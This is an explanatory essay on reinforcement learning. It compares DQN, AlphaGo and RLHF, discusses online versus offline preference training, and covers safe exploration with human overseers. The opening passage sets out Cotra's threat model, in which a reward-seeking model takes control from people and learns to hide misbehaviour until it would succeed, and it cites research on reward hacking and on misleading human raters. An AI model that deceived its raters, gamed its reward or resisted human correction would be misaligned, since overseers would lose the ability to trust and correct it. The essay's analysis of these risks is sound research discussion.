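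5. Once many copies of the model do work that people can no longer follow, people lose the power to correct it. A model that wants reward, or has some other aim of its own, can then get more of what it wants by taking control than by continuing to please them.

Cotra concludes that an AI takeover is likely unless developers go beyond this basic safety work. Cotra thinks penalising early signs of trouble is not enough, because it could teach the model to wait until misbehaviour would succeed.

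The fourth premise has the best support. The misconception tests showed that raters reward some false answers, and the GPT-4o update showed that a company can strengthen such a reward by accident. Whether the fifth premise follows is more disputable. A training process that favours high scores may produce a model that aims at high scores, but it may also produce a set of habits, such as giving way when someone objects. An assistant that changes its answer from China to India gains nothing by it once training is over, so the change looks more like a habit than a plan. Cotra replies that a model with other motives would still have reasons to resist human control, but this assumes that the model has long-term aims.

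Experiments have not settled the matter. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes a 2025 Anthropic result in which models that learned to exploit flaws in the rewards for coding tasks also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. This suggests that learning to cheat on a reward can affect a model's behaviour more widely, although those rewards were for code, not for pleasing a rater. In Wen and colleagues' study, a detector that had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a deliberately sabotaged model did little better than chance on a model trained with RLHF. This could mean that misleading behaviour is hard to detect when nobody planted it, or that the model did not represent its errors as errors, so the detector had nothing to find. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate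 a reward model on purpose, and warned that their formulas might not hold for models that could.

One reply to Cotra is that human feedback is still better than the cruder rewards a developer might use instead. Research on summarization provides good evidence for this. The traditional automatic measure, ROUGE, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written one. Stiennon and colleagues selected summaries by ROUGE and by their learned reward, with increasing pressure. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with the learned reward. On summaries from their best models, ROUGE agreed with people only about half the time, no better than chance. A company that replaced human feedback with a measure like ROUGE would have a worse reward and still face over-optimization.

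The reply explains which reward to choose today, but Cotra's argument is about whether the better one is good enough for much more capable systems. Improving the reward can also make the remaining failures harder to see. Wen and colleagues point out that when a policy exploits a crude reward, people can usually recognise and reject the bad work it produces, such as a barely readable summary with a high ROUGE score. They accept the work if the policy exploits human judgement instead.

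The remedy that most directly addresses the fourth premise is to help raters catch more mistakes, so that a policy is rewarded less often for misleading them. Researchers have tried using models to criticise another model's answer, break a task into parts that a person can check, write tests for a program, or argue against each other before a human judge. Wen and colleagues note that few of these methods have been tested on the errors that matter most here, those that a policy has learned to make convincing.

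## DQN, AlphaGo and RLHF compared

A language model trained on human approval can raise its reward by convincing people of something false. DQN and AlphaGo, which DeepMind built in the 2010s, could not do this because their reward came from the rules of a game. Both learned by trial and error over millions of moves, and they are still the standard examples of what the method can do when the reward is exact and mistakes do no harm.

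### DQN: learning from the score

DQN (deep Q-network) is a neural network that learns to play games for the Atari 2600, a console from the 1970s. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) gave it roughly what a human player has: the picture on the screen, the score and a choice of 4 to 18 joystick actions.

The Q in DQN stands for the value of an action, where Q(s, a) is the return a player can expect after taking action a in state s and playing as well as possible from then on. A player who knew these values could play perfectly by always taking the action with the highest value. DQN estimates the values and gets its policy from them, whereas the slot-machine player adjusted the probabilities of the levers directly.

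*Q-learning* improves the estimates one step at a time. The system takes action a in state s, receives the reward r, arrives in a new state s′ and makes this update:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here α is the step size, γ is the discount, and the maximum is the highest value of any action in the new state. Say the current estimate is 2, the action earns a reward of 1, the discount is 0.9 and the best action in the new state has an estimated value of 3. The target is then 1 + 0.9 × 3, or 3.7. The current estimate is 1.7 below the target, and a step size of 0.5 corrects half the error, so the new estimate is 2.85.

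Because the target itself contains an estimate, value can spread backwards from a reward to the actions that led to it. In the machine with the red and green lamp, lever C pays three coins when the lamp is green. If the run ends there, the value of C under green climbs towards 3. Lever A under red pays nothing, but its target rises towards 0 + 0.9 × 3, or 2.7, and its value rises too. In an Atari game, thousands of steps can separate an action from its effect on the score, and Q-learning connects them by repeating this backward transfer many times.

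A table of six values is enough for two lamps and three levers, but a table is useless for video because the player hardly ever sees the same sequence of pictures twice. DQN therefore uses a network that takes in the last four frames, each reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and outputs a value for each action. Training reduces the squared difference between the network's value and the target. Earlier researchers had found that Q-learning with a neural network could become unstable, with its estimates growing without limit, and much of DQN's design is meant to prevent this.

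During training, DQN takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest value. Mnih and colleagues lowered ε from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and then left it there. Even after DQN had learned to play well, about one in ten of its training moves was random, which lost it some points but gave it a chance to discover better ways to play.

DQN also stores its experience as records of a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. The network trains on random batches of 32 records from the most recent million. This *experience replay* uses each record many times and mixes up successive frames, which are nearly identical. It also breaks a feedback loop. If the network currently favours moving left, most of its new experience comes from the left side of the screen, and training on that alone could leave it stuck there. *From Pixels to Actions*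 (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that performance deteriorated severely when the researchers turned replay off.

Another problem is that every update to the network also shifts the targets it is trained to match. The 2015 version of DQN therefore computes the targets with a *target network*, a copy of the network that stays fixed for 10,000 updates and is then replaced with a new copy.

The 2013 version of DQN trained for 10 million frames on each of seven games. It beat all earlier learning methods on six of them and an expert human player on three. The 2015 version used the same design and settings for 49 games, but it trained from scratch on each one for 50 million frames, about 38 days of play. It outperformed earlier methods on 43 games. On more than half of the 49, it reached over 75% of a professional games tester's level, on a scale where random play counts as zero. In Breakout,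 where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, it learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall so that the ball could knock out bricks from behind.

Mnih and colleagues made one change to the reward. Because scores differ enormously between games, they counted every gain as +1 and every loss as −1 during training. DQN therefore received the same reward for a large gain as for a small one, and the total it maximised was not exactly the game's score.

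### AlphaGo: human games, then self-play

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines. A position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with about 35 and 80 in chess, so no computer can search all the continuations. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, used a simple reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and zero for every move before the end.

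AlphaGo's training began with imitation. A policy network learned to predict strong amateurs' moves using 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games. On positions it had not seen, it chose the human player's move 57% of the time.

A copy of this network then played about 1.28 million games against earlier versions of itself. After each game, training adjusted the probability of every move according to the result z:

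change in the policy's weights ∝ z × ∇ log p(a | s)

This update has the same general form as the one used in RLHF, with the result of the game measuring how good each move was. It wrongly makes a good move in a lost game less likely, but over many games good moves appear more often in wins. The self-play stage took one day, and the new network beat the imitation network in more than 80% of their games. Without looking ahead, the new network also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program. The best earlier network trained only by imitation had won 11%.

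AlphaGo also needed a way to judge an unfinished game. Silver and colleagues first trained a *value network* to predict the winner from positions in the human games, but it memorised the results, because successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same outcome. They solved this by generating over 30 million games of self-play and training on one position from each.

In a match, AlphaGo combines its networks through *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores possible continuations by simulating them thousands of times. At each position, a simulation follows the move with the highest sum of two numbers: the average result of earlier simulations through that move, and a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. A move with a probability of 40% that the search has tried three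 times gets the same bonus as an untried move with a probability of 10%. When a simulation reaches a position the search has not explored, AlphaGo averages the value network's prediction with the result of a fast playout to the end of the game, then adds the result to the averages for the moves along the path. After the last simulation, it plays the move that the search tried most often.

AlphaGo did not use DQN, although some texts say it did. DQN learns the values of actions by Q-learning, whereas AlphaGo's training adjusted the probabilities of moves directly and taught a separate network to predict the winner. The confusion may come from the notation, since Silver and colleagues write Q for the average result of a move in the search.

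AlphaGo's strength came only partly from trial and error. Its search worked better with move probabilities from the imitation network than with those from the stronger self-play network, presumably because human players consider a wider range of promising moves. Self-play contributed mainly through the value network, which learned from the self-play network's games.

AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none in a formal match, though Fan Hui won two of five faster, informal games. In March 2016 a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, four games to one.

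Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how it started from a network with random weights and was given only the rules. It played against itself, choosing each move with a search of 1,600 simulations, and the network was trained to predict the moves the search chose and the winner of the game. The search usually finds better moves than the network would alone, so each round of training gives the next search a better starting point. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. After 36 hours it overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it won all 100 games of a match against that version.

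As a check, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. It predicted professional moves better than the self-taught player did, but the self-taught player defeated it within the first day of training. Human examples had helped the original AlphaGo get started, but being better at imitating people did not make this network better at winning.

### What the games provided

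DQN and AlphaGo could both rely on an exact score that was very easy to obtain. They could also restart as many times as needed, and their losses harmed nobody. AlphaGo Zero, for example, played 4.9 million games against itself.

Self-play also gave the program an equal opponent in every game. A beginner who plays only champions never wins and so gets no useful reward. In self-play, one side won even when both moved at random, so the program could learn from the first game on. A language model that writes random tokens gets no useful reward to learn from.

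The table sets the two systems beside InstructGPT, the model that made RLHF standard.

| | DQN | AlphaGo | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the reward | Changes in the game's score | Win or loss under the rules of Go | A reward model trained on contractors' rankings |
| Length of an episode | One game, up to thousands of actions | One game of about 150 moves, with a reward only at the end | One answer, with a reward only at the end |
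| Starting knowledge | None | 160,000 human games (none for AlphaGo Zero) | GPT-3's training on text, then contractors' example answers |
| Number of trials | 50 million frames for each game | 1.28 million games for the policy and over 30 million for the value network (4.9 million for AlphaGo Zero) | About 256,000 answers to 31,000 prompts |
| Who bears an error during training | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody, though users may suffer later if the reward was wrong |
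| Measure of success | Score, compared with a professional tester's | Games won against programs and professionals | People's choices between its answers and GPT-3's |

AlphaGo's method is closer to InstructGPT's than to DQN's. Both AlphaGo and InstructGPT began by imitating people, then adjusted the probabilities of their actions according to a single reward at the end of each game or response. They differ most in how the reward relates to the measure of success. In Go, the two are the same. InstructGPT's training raised the score of a reward model, but people still had to judge whether they liked the answers better.

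### Is RLHF trial and error?

RLHF fits the definition of learning by trial and error, since it reinforces the better of the policy's own answers. Its trials are unusual because nobody acts on the answers the policy gives in training, so dangerous medical advice never reaches a patient. The closest anyone comes to being harmed is when contractors have to read disturbing text to compare answers, which happens mostly outside the reinforcement learning stage.

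Whether RLHF counts as reinforcement learning is disputed. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, argues in *RLHF is just barely RL* (2024) that it barely does. He imagines training AlphaGo by RLHF. People would compare pairs of board positions and pick the one they preferred, a reward model would be trained on perhaps 100,000 of these comparisons, and the policy would then learn to reach positions that the reward model scored highly. Karpathy expects this to fail for two reasons. The comparisons record a "vibe check" of the board, which may be a poor guide to who is winning. Worse, the policy would soon find odd positions that score very well only because they are unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

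Karpathy thinks language models face the same problem. A developer can run RLHF for a few hundred or a few thousand steps before the policy starts to exploit the reward model, for example by answering prompts with "the" repeated many times. AlphaGo Zero trained for three days and 700,000 updates, and its play was still improving at the end. Karpathy still considers RLHF useful, mainly because judging an answer is easier than writing one.

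The imagined experiment illustrates over-optimization fairly, and AlphaGo Zero's victory over the network that imitated experts supports the idea that human judgement can hold a system back. But Karpathy's two reasons both concern the reward. They show that RLHF learns from a worse reward than AlphaGo did, and it can do that and still learn by trial and error. An exact score can also be exploited. Mnih and colleagues mention an earlier method, based on simulated evolution, whose strategies exploited design flaws in several Atari games. If an exploitable reward meant that a method was not reinforcement learning, some systems that learn to play Atari games would be excluded too.

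Karpathy also wrote in 2024 that nobody had convincingly shown "actual" reinforcement learning on a language model at scale in an open domain. Models such as DeepSeek-R1 were soon trained at large scale on problems with checkable answers, but this kind of training does not provide an objective reward for a joke or a summary. According to The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's bearish on reinforcement learning*, Karpathy later favoured interactive environments, in which a model makes decisions and can test how well they work.

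Another objection is that the task in RLHF is closer to playing a slot machine, where each pull gets its own payout, than to a game of many moves. Lambert adds that ordinary reinforcement learning treats the reward as a fixed part of the environment, while in RLHF the developer builds it. He concludes that RLHF borrows heavily from reinforcement learning but is very different from it in practice.

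Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, take this argument furthest. They study GRPO with verifiable rewards, not RLHF, but the structure is the same. The state is only the text so far, each action adds a token to it, and the algorithm spreads the final reward evenly over all the tokens. If the model writes four answers to a maths problem and one is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. GRPO gives the correct answer an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or 1.73, and each wrong answer −0.25/0.43, or −0.58. Without the clipping and the KL penalty, the update is supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers, with a positive weight for the correct one and negative weights for the others. Samineni and colleagues trained models this way on school maths problems and number puzzles, and the results were comparable to those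 of GRPO.

Yet this simplification would also apply to much of AlphaGo. The updates in its self-play stage were also a weighted form of imitation, with a weight of +1 for every move by the winner and −1 for every move by the loser. AlphaGo differed in having an opponent who replied to each move, so its policy had to cope with positions it did not choose, whereas a language model writing a single answer gets no reply until it has finished.

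RLHF has no opponent, which makes the problem simpler, but it still needs trials. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) places RLHF in a line of work on machine translation that predates today's chatbots, in which a system proposed a whole translation, received feedback from a user and adjusted. Researchers treated this as a bandit problem, where the central difficulty is still how much to explore. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the reward model as the environment in which the language model learns. Samineni and colleagues attribute the value of this training to exploring with the current policy and filtering by outcome. Those are the two ingredients of trial and error, so their argument is more about how complicated the algorithm needs to be than about whether the trials matter.

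### Fresh answers or a fixed set

If the trials matter, a model that learns from its own fresh answers should do better than one that learns from a fixed set. DPO is convenient for testing this because its loss works with either kind of data. The usual form, called *offline*, uses a fixed set of comparisons. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the *online* form. The current model writes several answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the DPO loss treats the highest-scoring answer as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected. The updated model then repeats the cycle with new answers.

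Online training usually gives better results than offline training. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy et al., 2025) cites comparisons by universities, companies and open-source developers that all support this. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), a Google DeepMind study, found that neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data was enough to explain the difference. Models trained offline became better at telling which of two answers people would prefer, but worse at writing good ones.

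Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how often they updated the model that writes the answers to match the model in training. They started from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and trained separate models for chat, using a reward model to score answers, and for maths, using an automatic check of the final answer. The chat column gives the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to reference answers, after correcting for length. The maths column gives accuracy on competition problems.

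| Training | Chat | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Offline DPO | 53.2% | 53.7% |
| DPO with an updated writer every 10 steps | 81.6% | 57.2% |
| Online DPO | 83.1% | 58.7% |
| GRPO | 75.2% | 58.1% |

Offline DPO also used answers from the starting model, scored by the same reward model or the same check, so it differed from the online methods in getting no fresh answers. That mattered a lot, especially for chat. The algorithm mattered less, since online DPO did at least as well as GRPO. The answers also didn't have to come from the very latest version of the model. DQN also learned from records up to a million frames old, but it kept adding new ones, which offline DPO never does.

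The more effective trial and error is, the more it exploits faults in the reward. In the chat experiments, the online models' answers grew longer because the reward model scored longer answers higher. Lanchantin and colleagues compensated by using a length-adjusted reward to choose the final version of each model, but this could not correct for what the reward left out. The model trained online on chat alone fell from 47.4% to 35.0% on the maths problems.

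One explanation of why fresh answers help is that they improve *coverage*, which measures how well the answers in the data represent those a better policy would give. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses how coverage changes during training. As the policy improves, it produces good answers more often, so the next batch of comparisons provides more information about them. A learner restricted to answers from the starting model gets good ones only as often as that model happens to produce them. In the paper's analysis, this disadvantage can be exponentially large.

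This reasoning assumes that the starting model writes good answers at least sometimes. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, found that the benefit depends on the model. They used DPO to train three models, either on each model's own answers or on a fixed collection of other models' answers, and had the same automatic judge label both sets. On the same kind of chat test, Llama-3 gained 9.5 percentage points from its own answers and 3.1 from the fixed collection. Zephyr, a weaker model, gained less from its own answers (5.6 points) than from the collection (12.7). After one round of training on the collection, however, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from its own answers and only 3.0 from more of the collection. Phi-2, the smallest of the three, lost 1.6 points when it started with its own answers, but a change that small may be due to chance.

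Sun and colleagues conclude that a model first needs varied examples to learn what people prefer, and can then refine its behaviour by comparing its own attempts. The original AlphaGo learned in the same order, first from human games and then from self-play. AlphaGo Zero could skip the first step because even its random games produced winners, whereas the better of two answers from a weak language model may still be bad.

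Besides using fresh answers, the online forms of DPO train a separate reward model first, whereas offline DPO usually learns directly from people's choices. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) draws attention to this difference. A reward model trained on the same choices contains no extra information, so one might expect it not to matter.

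Zhang and colleagues tested this with a strong reward model in place of human judges, as Gao and colleagues had done in their study of over-optimization. All the methods started from the same comparisons. Offline DPO reached an average win rate of 63.3%, and three rounds of DPO on new answers reached 72.7%. Another method, which used a reward model but no new answers, reached 68.0%, about halfway between the two. If the reward model gave the chosen answer a 70% chance of being preferred, the researchers set the training target between 70% and 100% instead of treating the choice as certain.

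A reward model reduces each answer to one number, which makes it less flexible than a language model. When Zhang and colleagues flipped labels at random, the language model could memorise the flipped labels but the reward model could not. The reward model therefore seems to filter out some of the noise in people's choices. Lanchantin and colleagues' offline models were trained on a reward model's labels and still fell far behind, so fresh answers must provide a separate benefit.

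The filter has limits. In another test, Zhang and colleagues reversed 45% of the comparisons, which left almost no information about which answer was better. Offline DPO learned almost nothing from this data, and its answers beat the starting model's 52% of the time. The version with new answers used the faulty reward model to select which ones to reinforce in every round, and after three rounds the trained model beat the starting model only 17% of the time.

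## Why trial and error fails where mistakes are costly

When reversed comparisons ruined a model, Zhang and colleagues could delete it and start again. Researchers could do the same with all the systems compared so far. But a learner that doses patients, drives a car or runs a power grid can make mistakes that nobody can undo.

### Poor actions and costly errors

Some errors do real harm or cannot be undone, while others merely earn less reward than a better action would have. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, illustrate the difference with a car learning to drive. It may drive too slowly for a while, but it must not hit a pedestrian, even on its first day. In their approach, a human overseer, rather than a formula, determines which actions would be unacceptable under any circumstances.

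The usual theory judges a learner by its average result over many steps, on the assumption that it can make up for a poor action later. Averages are misleading when an error is irreparable. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) points out that driving superbly after a crash does not compensate for it. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) therefore multiply the payoffs of the steps instead of adding them. Each payoff is the chance of getting through that step without irreparable harm, so the product is the chance of getting through all of them.

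Suppose a learner's chance of a fatal mistake is 1/2 on its first step, 1/3 on its second, 1/4 on its third and so on. Its chance of surviving 999 steps is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 999/1000, or one in a thousand. The learner still does well by the usual standard, because its average chance of a fatal mistake over those steps is about 0.65% and keeps falling towards zero with more steps.

### What one failed trial costs

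In 2006, six healthy volunteers in London received the first human dose of TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates the immune system. The dose was 500 times smaller than one that had been safe in animals, but all six went into intensive care with failure of several organs (Attarwala, 2010, *TGN1412*). The researchers had given the drug to all of them at once, and European regulators now recommend giving a new drug to one volunteer before the others. In 1993, the antiviral drug fialuridine killed five patients and left two others needing liver transplants, according to *Beyond Body Weight*, a review of dosing methods. In 2016, a healthy volunteer died in another first-in-human study, in Rennes, according to *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development*. Human experts chose all of these doses, with animal data to guide them.

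A failed trial in driving can dent a car or kill someone. *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's RAND report on testing self-driving cars, gives the American figures for 2013 as 32,719 deaths and 2.3 million reported injuries, or 1.09 deaths and 77 injuries per 100 million miles. Deaths are so rare per mile that a learner would get very little experience of the outcome it most needs to avoid.

On a power grid, a local fault can spread to a whole country. On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply in a cascade lasting about 90 seconds, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, attributes the blackout to many interacting factors, including gaps in voltage control. As the voltage rose, generators disconnected one after another. The blackout shows what a learning system's bad action on a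 live grid might set off, although no such system caused this one. More than 50 million people lost power, and Esade's *Are we prepared for the next blackout in Spain?* cites cost estimates from at most €800 million to €1.6 billion. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* puts the number of reported deaths at eight.

### The argument and its arithmetic

The case against trial and error in such tasks has three premises:

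1. A learner without prior knowledge avoids an action only after trying it, or something like it, and seeing the result.
2. Learning takes very many trials.
3. Some errors are unacceptable even once.

If all three are true, a learner that starts from nothing will either make unacceptable errors or fail to learn the task.

Saunders and colleagues defend the first premise for *model-free* learners, which, like DQN, estimate how good actions are without learning to predict their effects. Such a learner can't distinguish an untried fatal dose from an untried lever on a slot machine. Plaut and colleagues add that the problem is hopeless if a learner can find out about actions only by trying them, because an untried action could be wonderful or disastrous.

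Each exploratory step is another chance to make a serious mistake. Suppose a learner has ten actions, one of them fatal, and picks an action at random on 10% of its steps, as DQN did for most of its training. It then takes the fatal action by chance on 0.1 × 1/10 of its steps, or once in 100. It has a 37% chance of surviving 100 steps and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. Exploring on only 1% of steps reduces the rate to once in 1,000, but DQN needed 50 million frames to learn a game, and exploring less makes it slower to discover good actions. In practice, an action is usually fatal only in some situations. For example, turning the steering wheel sharply does no harm in an empty car park. This makes accidents rarer, but it also gives the learner fewer chances to find out which situations are dangerous.

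Checking that a policy is safe also takes many trials. If each trial fails with probability F, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − F)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that failures are rarer than 1 in 10,000, a tester needs a run so long that a system failing at exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of completing it:

0.9999ⁿ = 0.05, so n = log 0.05 / log 0.9999, or about 30,000.

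If one of the trials fails, the total rises to about 47,000. Kalra and Paddock used the same formula to calculate that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. To measure a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20%, the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles and kill about 96 people.

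These figures are for a policy that stays the same throughout the test. A learner changes its policy with every update, so the miles it drove before the update are evidence about a policy it no longer uses.

The third premise is a value judgement and the easiest to dispute, since people accept some risk of death whenever they drive. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) argues that requiring self-driving cars to be nearly flawless before release could lead to hundreds of thousands of avoidable deaths, partly because the technology improves faster in use. That is a good argument for releasing a car that already drives somewhat better than people, but not for letting an untrained system explore at random in traffic, where it would at first make far more errors than a human driver.

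### A person who blocks bad actions

One way around the first premise is to have a human overseer stop a dangerous action just before it takes effect. Saunders and colleagues tried this on three Atari games. At each step, the overseer saw the screen and the agent's proposed action. If the action was unacceptable, the overseer replaced it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty for its proposal.

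Two of the researchers blocked bad actions themselves for the first 4.5 hours of training, with the game slowed down so that they could keep up. They then trained a classifier to imitate their decisions, and it took over for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed. Because letting a bad action through was much worse than blocking a harmless one, they set the classifier to block an action even when it was far from certain that the action was bad.

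Nothing that happens in an Atari game is really catastrophic, so the researchers chose one outcome in each game to treat as a costly error:

| Game | Costly error | No oversight | Human, then classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | Over 10,000 errors | None |
| Space Invaders | The player shoots its own defensive barriers | Over 10,000 errors | None |
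| Road Runner | The player loses a life on the first level | Over 10,000 errors, 0.005 per frame | 0.0001 per frame |

The agents also learned to play Pong and Space Invaders well. The Pong classifier even worked on agents it had not been trained with, including one that had earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

In Road Runner, oversight made deaths 50 times rarer, but at 0.0001 per frame an agent still dies about 1,600 times in 16 million frames. The game rewards dying at the right moment, because the player then repeats part of the first level, where points are easier to get than on the second. An early version of the classifier blocked the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote, the character that chases it. The classifier's training data probably included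 too few examples of that position for it to recognise the danger. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels, which reduced the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

This failure resembles over-optimization of a reward model, except that each weakness the policy finds in the classifier leads to an accident instead of a bad answer with a high score.

Human oversight is also expensive. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time as

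time = seconds per observation × observations per attempted error × attempted errors needed.

In Pong, the overseer took 0.8 seconds per observation, the agent attempted an error once in 166 observations, and the classifier needed about 120 examples of errors. At those rates, collecting the examples takes about 4.4 hours. But after the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted an error only about once in 100,000 observations. If it had attempted errors that rarely from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. So the fewer errors an agent attempts, the longer it takes to train a classifier to guard against them.

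Harder games would take even longer. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges it could fall from, and a person would need at least a year to watch them. The researchers concluded that their method would not be feasible for such games, and suggested calling the overseer only when the agent approaches something dangerous or unfamiliar. The same problem would remain, because a system that decides when to call would have to recognise every new danger.

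The three games were also favourable cases, because a last-moment correction could always prevent the error. Many errors must be caught earlier. For example, an agent that loses a point in Pong may have made the decisive mistake hundreds of frames before, and an overseer would have to play well to notice it. Some real tasks also move too fast for any person to intervene.

### Why a large penalty is not enough

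A simpler proposal, to penalize serious errors so heavily that no gain could make up for one, can still let the learner make them. If a crash loses a million points, the policy with the highest return will avoid crashing, but the learner still has to find that policy, and it receives the penalty only after a crash. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, notes that even with large penalties, a learner may choose unsafe actions while exploring or in situations it has not met before.

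A few crashes may not be enough to teach an agent to stop crashing. In three games, Saunders and colleagues tested agents that received penalties for errors but had nobody to block their actions after an initial period of human oversight. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode. These agents made far fewer errors than agents trained without any oversight, but the errors did not appear to be dying out in any of the games.

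To find out why, the researchers measured how often an agent that had learned Pong under the classifier still attempted the forbidden move. The agent chose its actions by probability, so chance was one possible explanation.

| How the agent chose actions | Attempts per episode while learning | Attempts per episode with learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| By probability | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

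Removing randomness did not help while the agent was still learning, but switching off learning did. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability its network gave to a forbidden action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. Further training was undoing what the agent had learned about the danger. This is called *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network that trains on new data loses what it learned from older data. Saunders and colleagues demonstrated it only for Pong, so the errors in the other two games may have had other causes.

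*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) explains how a deep Q-network (DQN) agent can forget to avoid a danger. Once the agent has learned to stay away from a cliff, it stops adding records of falls to its replay memory, and the old ones eventually drop out. With no falls left in the training data, updates about other situations can raise the estimated value of stepping off the cliff, because all the estimates depend on the same weights. The agent then falls again and relearns to avoid the cliff. Keeping every record would not solve the problem, because falls would become a vanishing share of the data. This forgetting does not occur when the values are stored in a table with a separate entry for each action.

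Lipton and colleagues built a simple game to demonstrate the problem. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and moves left or right by about 0.01 at a time. The reward at each step equals the position, so it increases to the right, but a player who goes past 1 falls off and the episode ends. A good policy is to go right when low on the hill and left when close to the edge. DQN quickly learned to do this, but with more training it switched to always going right and fell off. It also kept failing at a constant rate in Cart-Pole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a cart. Lipton and colleagues compare the hill to a robot barber that earns more reward the closer it shaves, right up to the point where the blade cuts the customer.

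Their remedy is a second network, which they call a *fear model*, that predicts the probability F of a catastrophe within a set number of steps. It has its own permanent store of dangerous states, and half of its training examples come from there. The target for DQN's value estimate becomes

r + max Q(s′, a′) − λ × F(s′)

where λ sets the size of the deduction. On the hill, λ was 40 and no step could earn more than 1, so even a 10% predicted chance of falling subtracted four times the largest possible reward. With this change, all the agents stopped falling off within 14 episodes. Simply replaying the records of catastrophes more often had not helped.

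The fear model also improved scores in three Atari games. In the submarine game Seaquest, however, the agent lost lives about as often as before, possibly because the extra points were worth the risk. The fear model learns from catastrophes that have already happened, so it makes repeated errors rarer but does not prevent the first ones.

The algorithm can make a penalty weaker than the developer intended. For Space Invaders, Saunders and colleagues used a version of DQN that counts every reward as +1 or −1, so they could not make the penalty for one error outweigh the points the agent might gain afterwards.

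Many real machines reject dangerous commands, as a robot does when a motor reaches its heat limit. This protects the machine but can hide the danger from the learner. Seurin, Preux and Pietquin (2019), in *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, note that a rejected action gives no reward and leaves the state unchanged. If the best action is worth 10 and the discount is 0.99, Q-learning moves the value of the rejected action towards 0.99 × 10, or 9.9. The dangerous action then looks almost as good as the best one, and better than a safe action worth 9. In a maze where only 3 of 15 actions were valid in each room, an ordinary DQN kept trying forbidden actions and reached the exit only 20% of the time. Seurin and colleagues added a term to the loss that pushes the values of rejected actions below those of valid ones, which reduced forbidden attempts and helped the agent find the exit.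 The learner therefore also needs a signal that the blocked action was bad, such as the penalty Saunders and colleagues gave their agents.

### Where the argument does not hold

The argument does not apply when mistakes do little harm and can be undone, as they could for DQN and AlphaGo. It is also weaker for learners with good prior knowledge, because they can avoid a harmful action without trying it. Saunders and colleagues give the example of chemists, who know to avoid certain chemicals even if nobody has ever been exposed to them. A robot can get such knowledge from a person. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method in which a robot that gets stuck repeats successful parts of a human demonstration instead of searching at random. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) have a robot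 learn several models of how its actions affect the world and require its behaviour to be safe under all of them.

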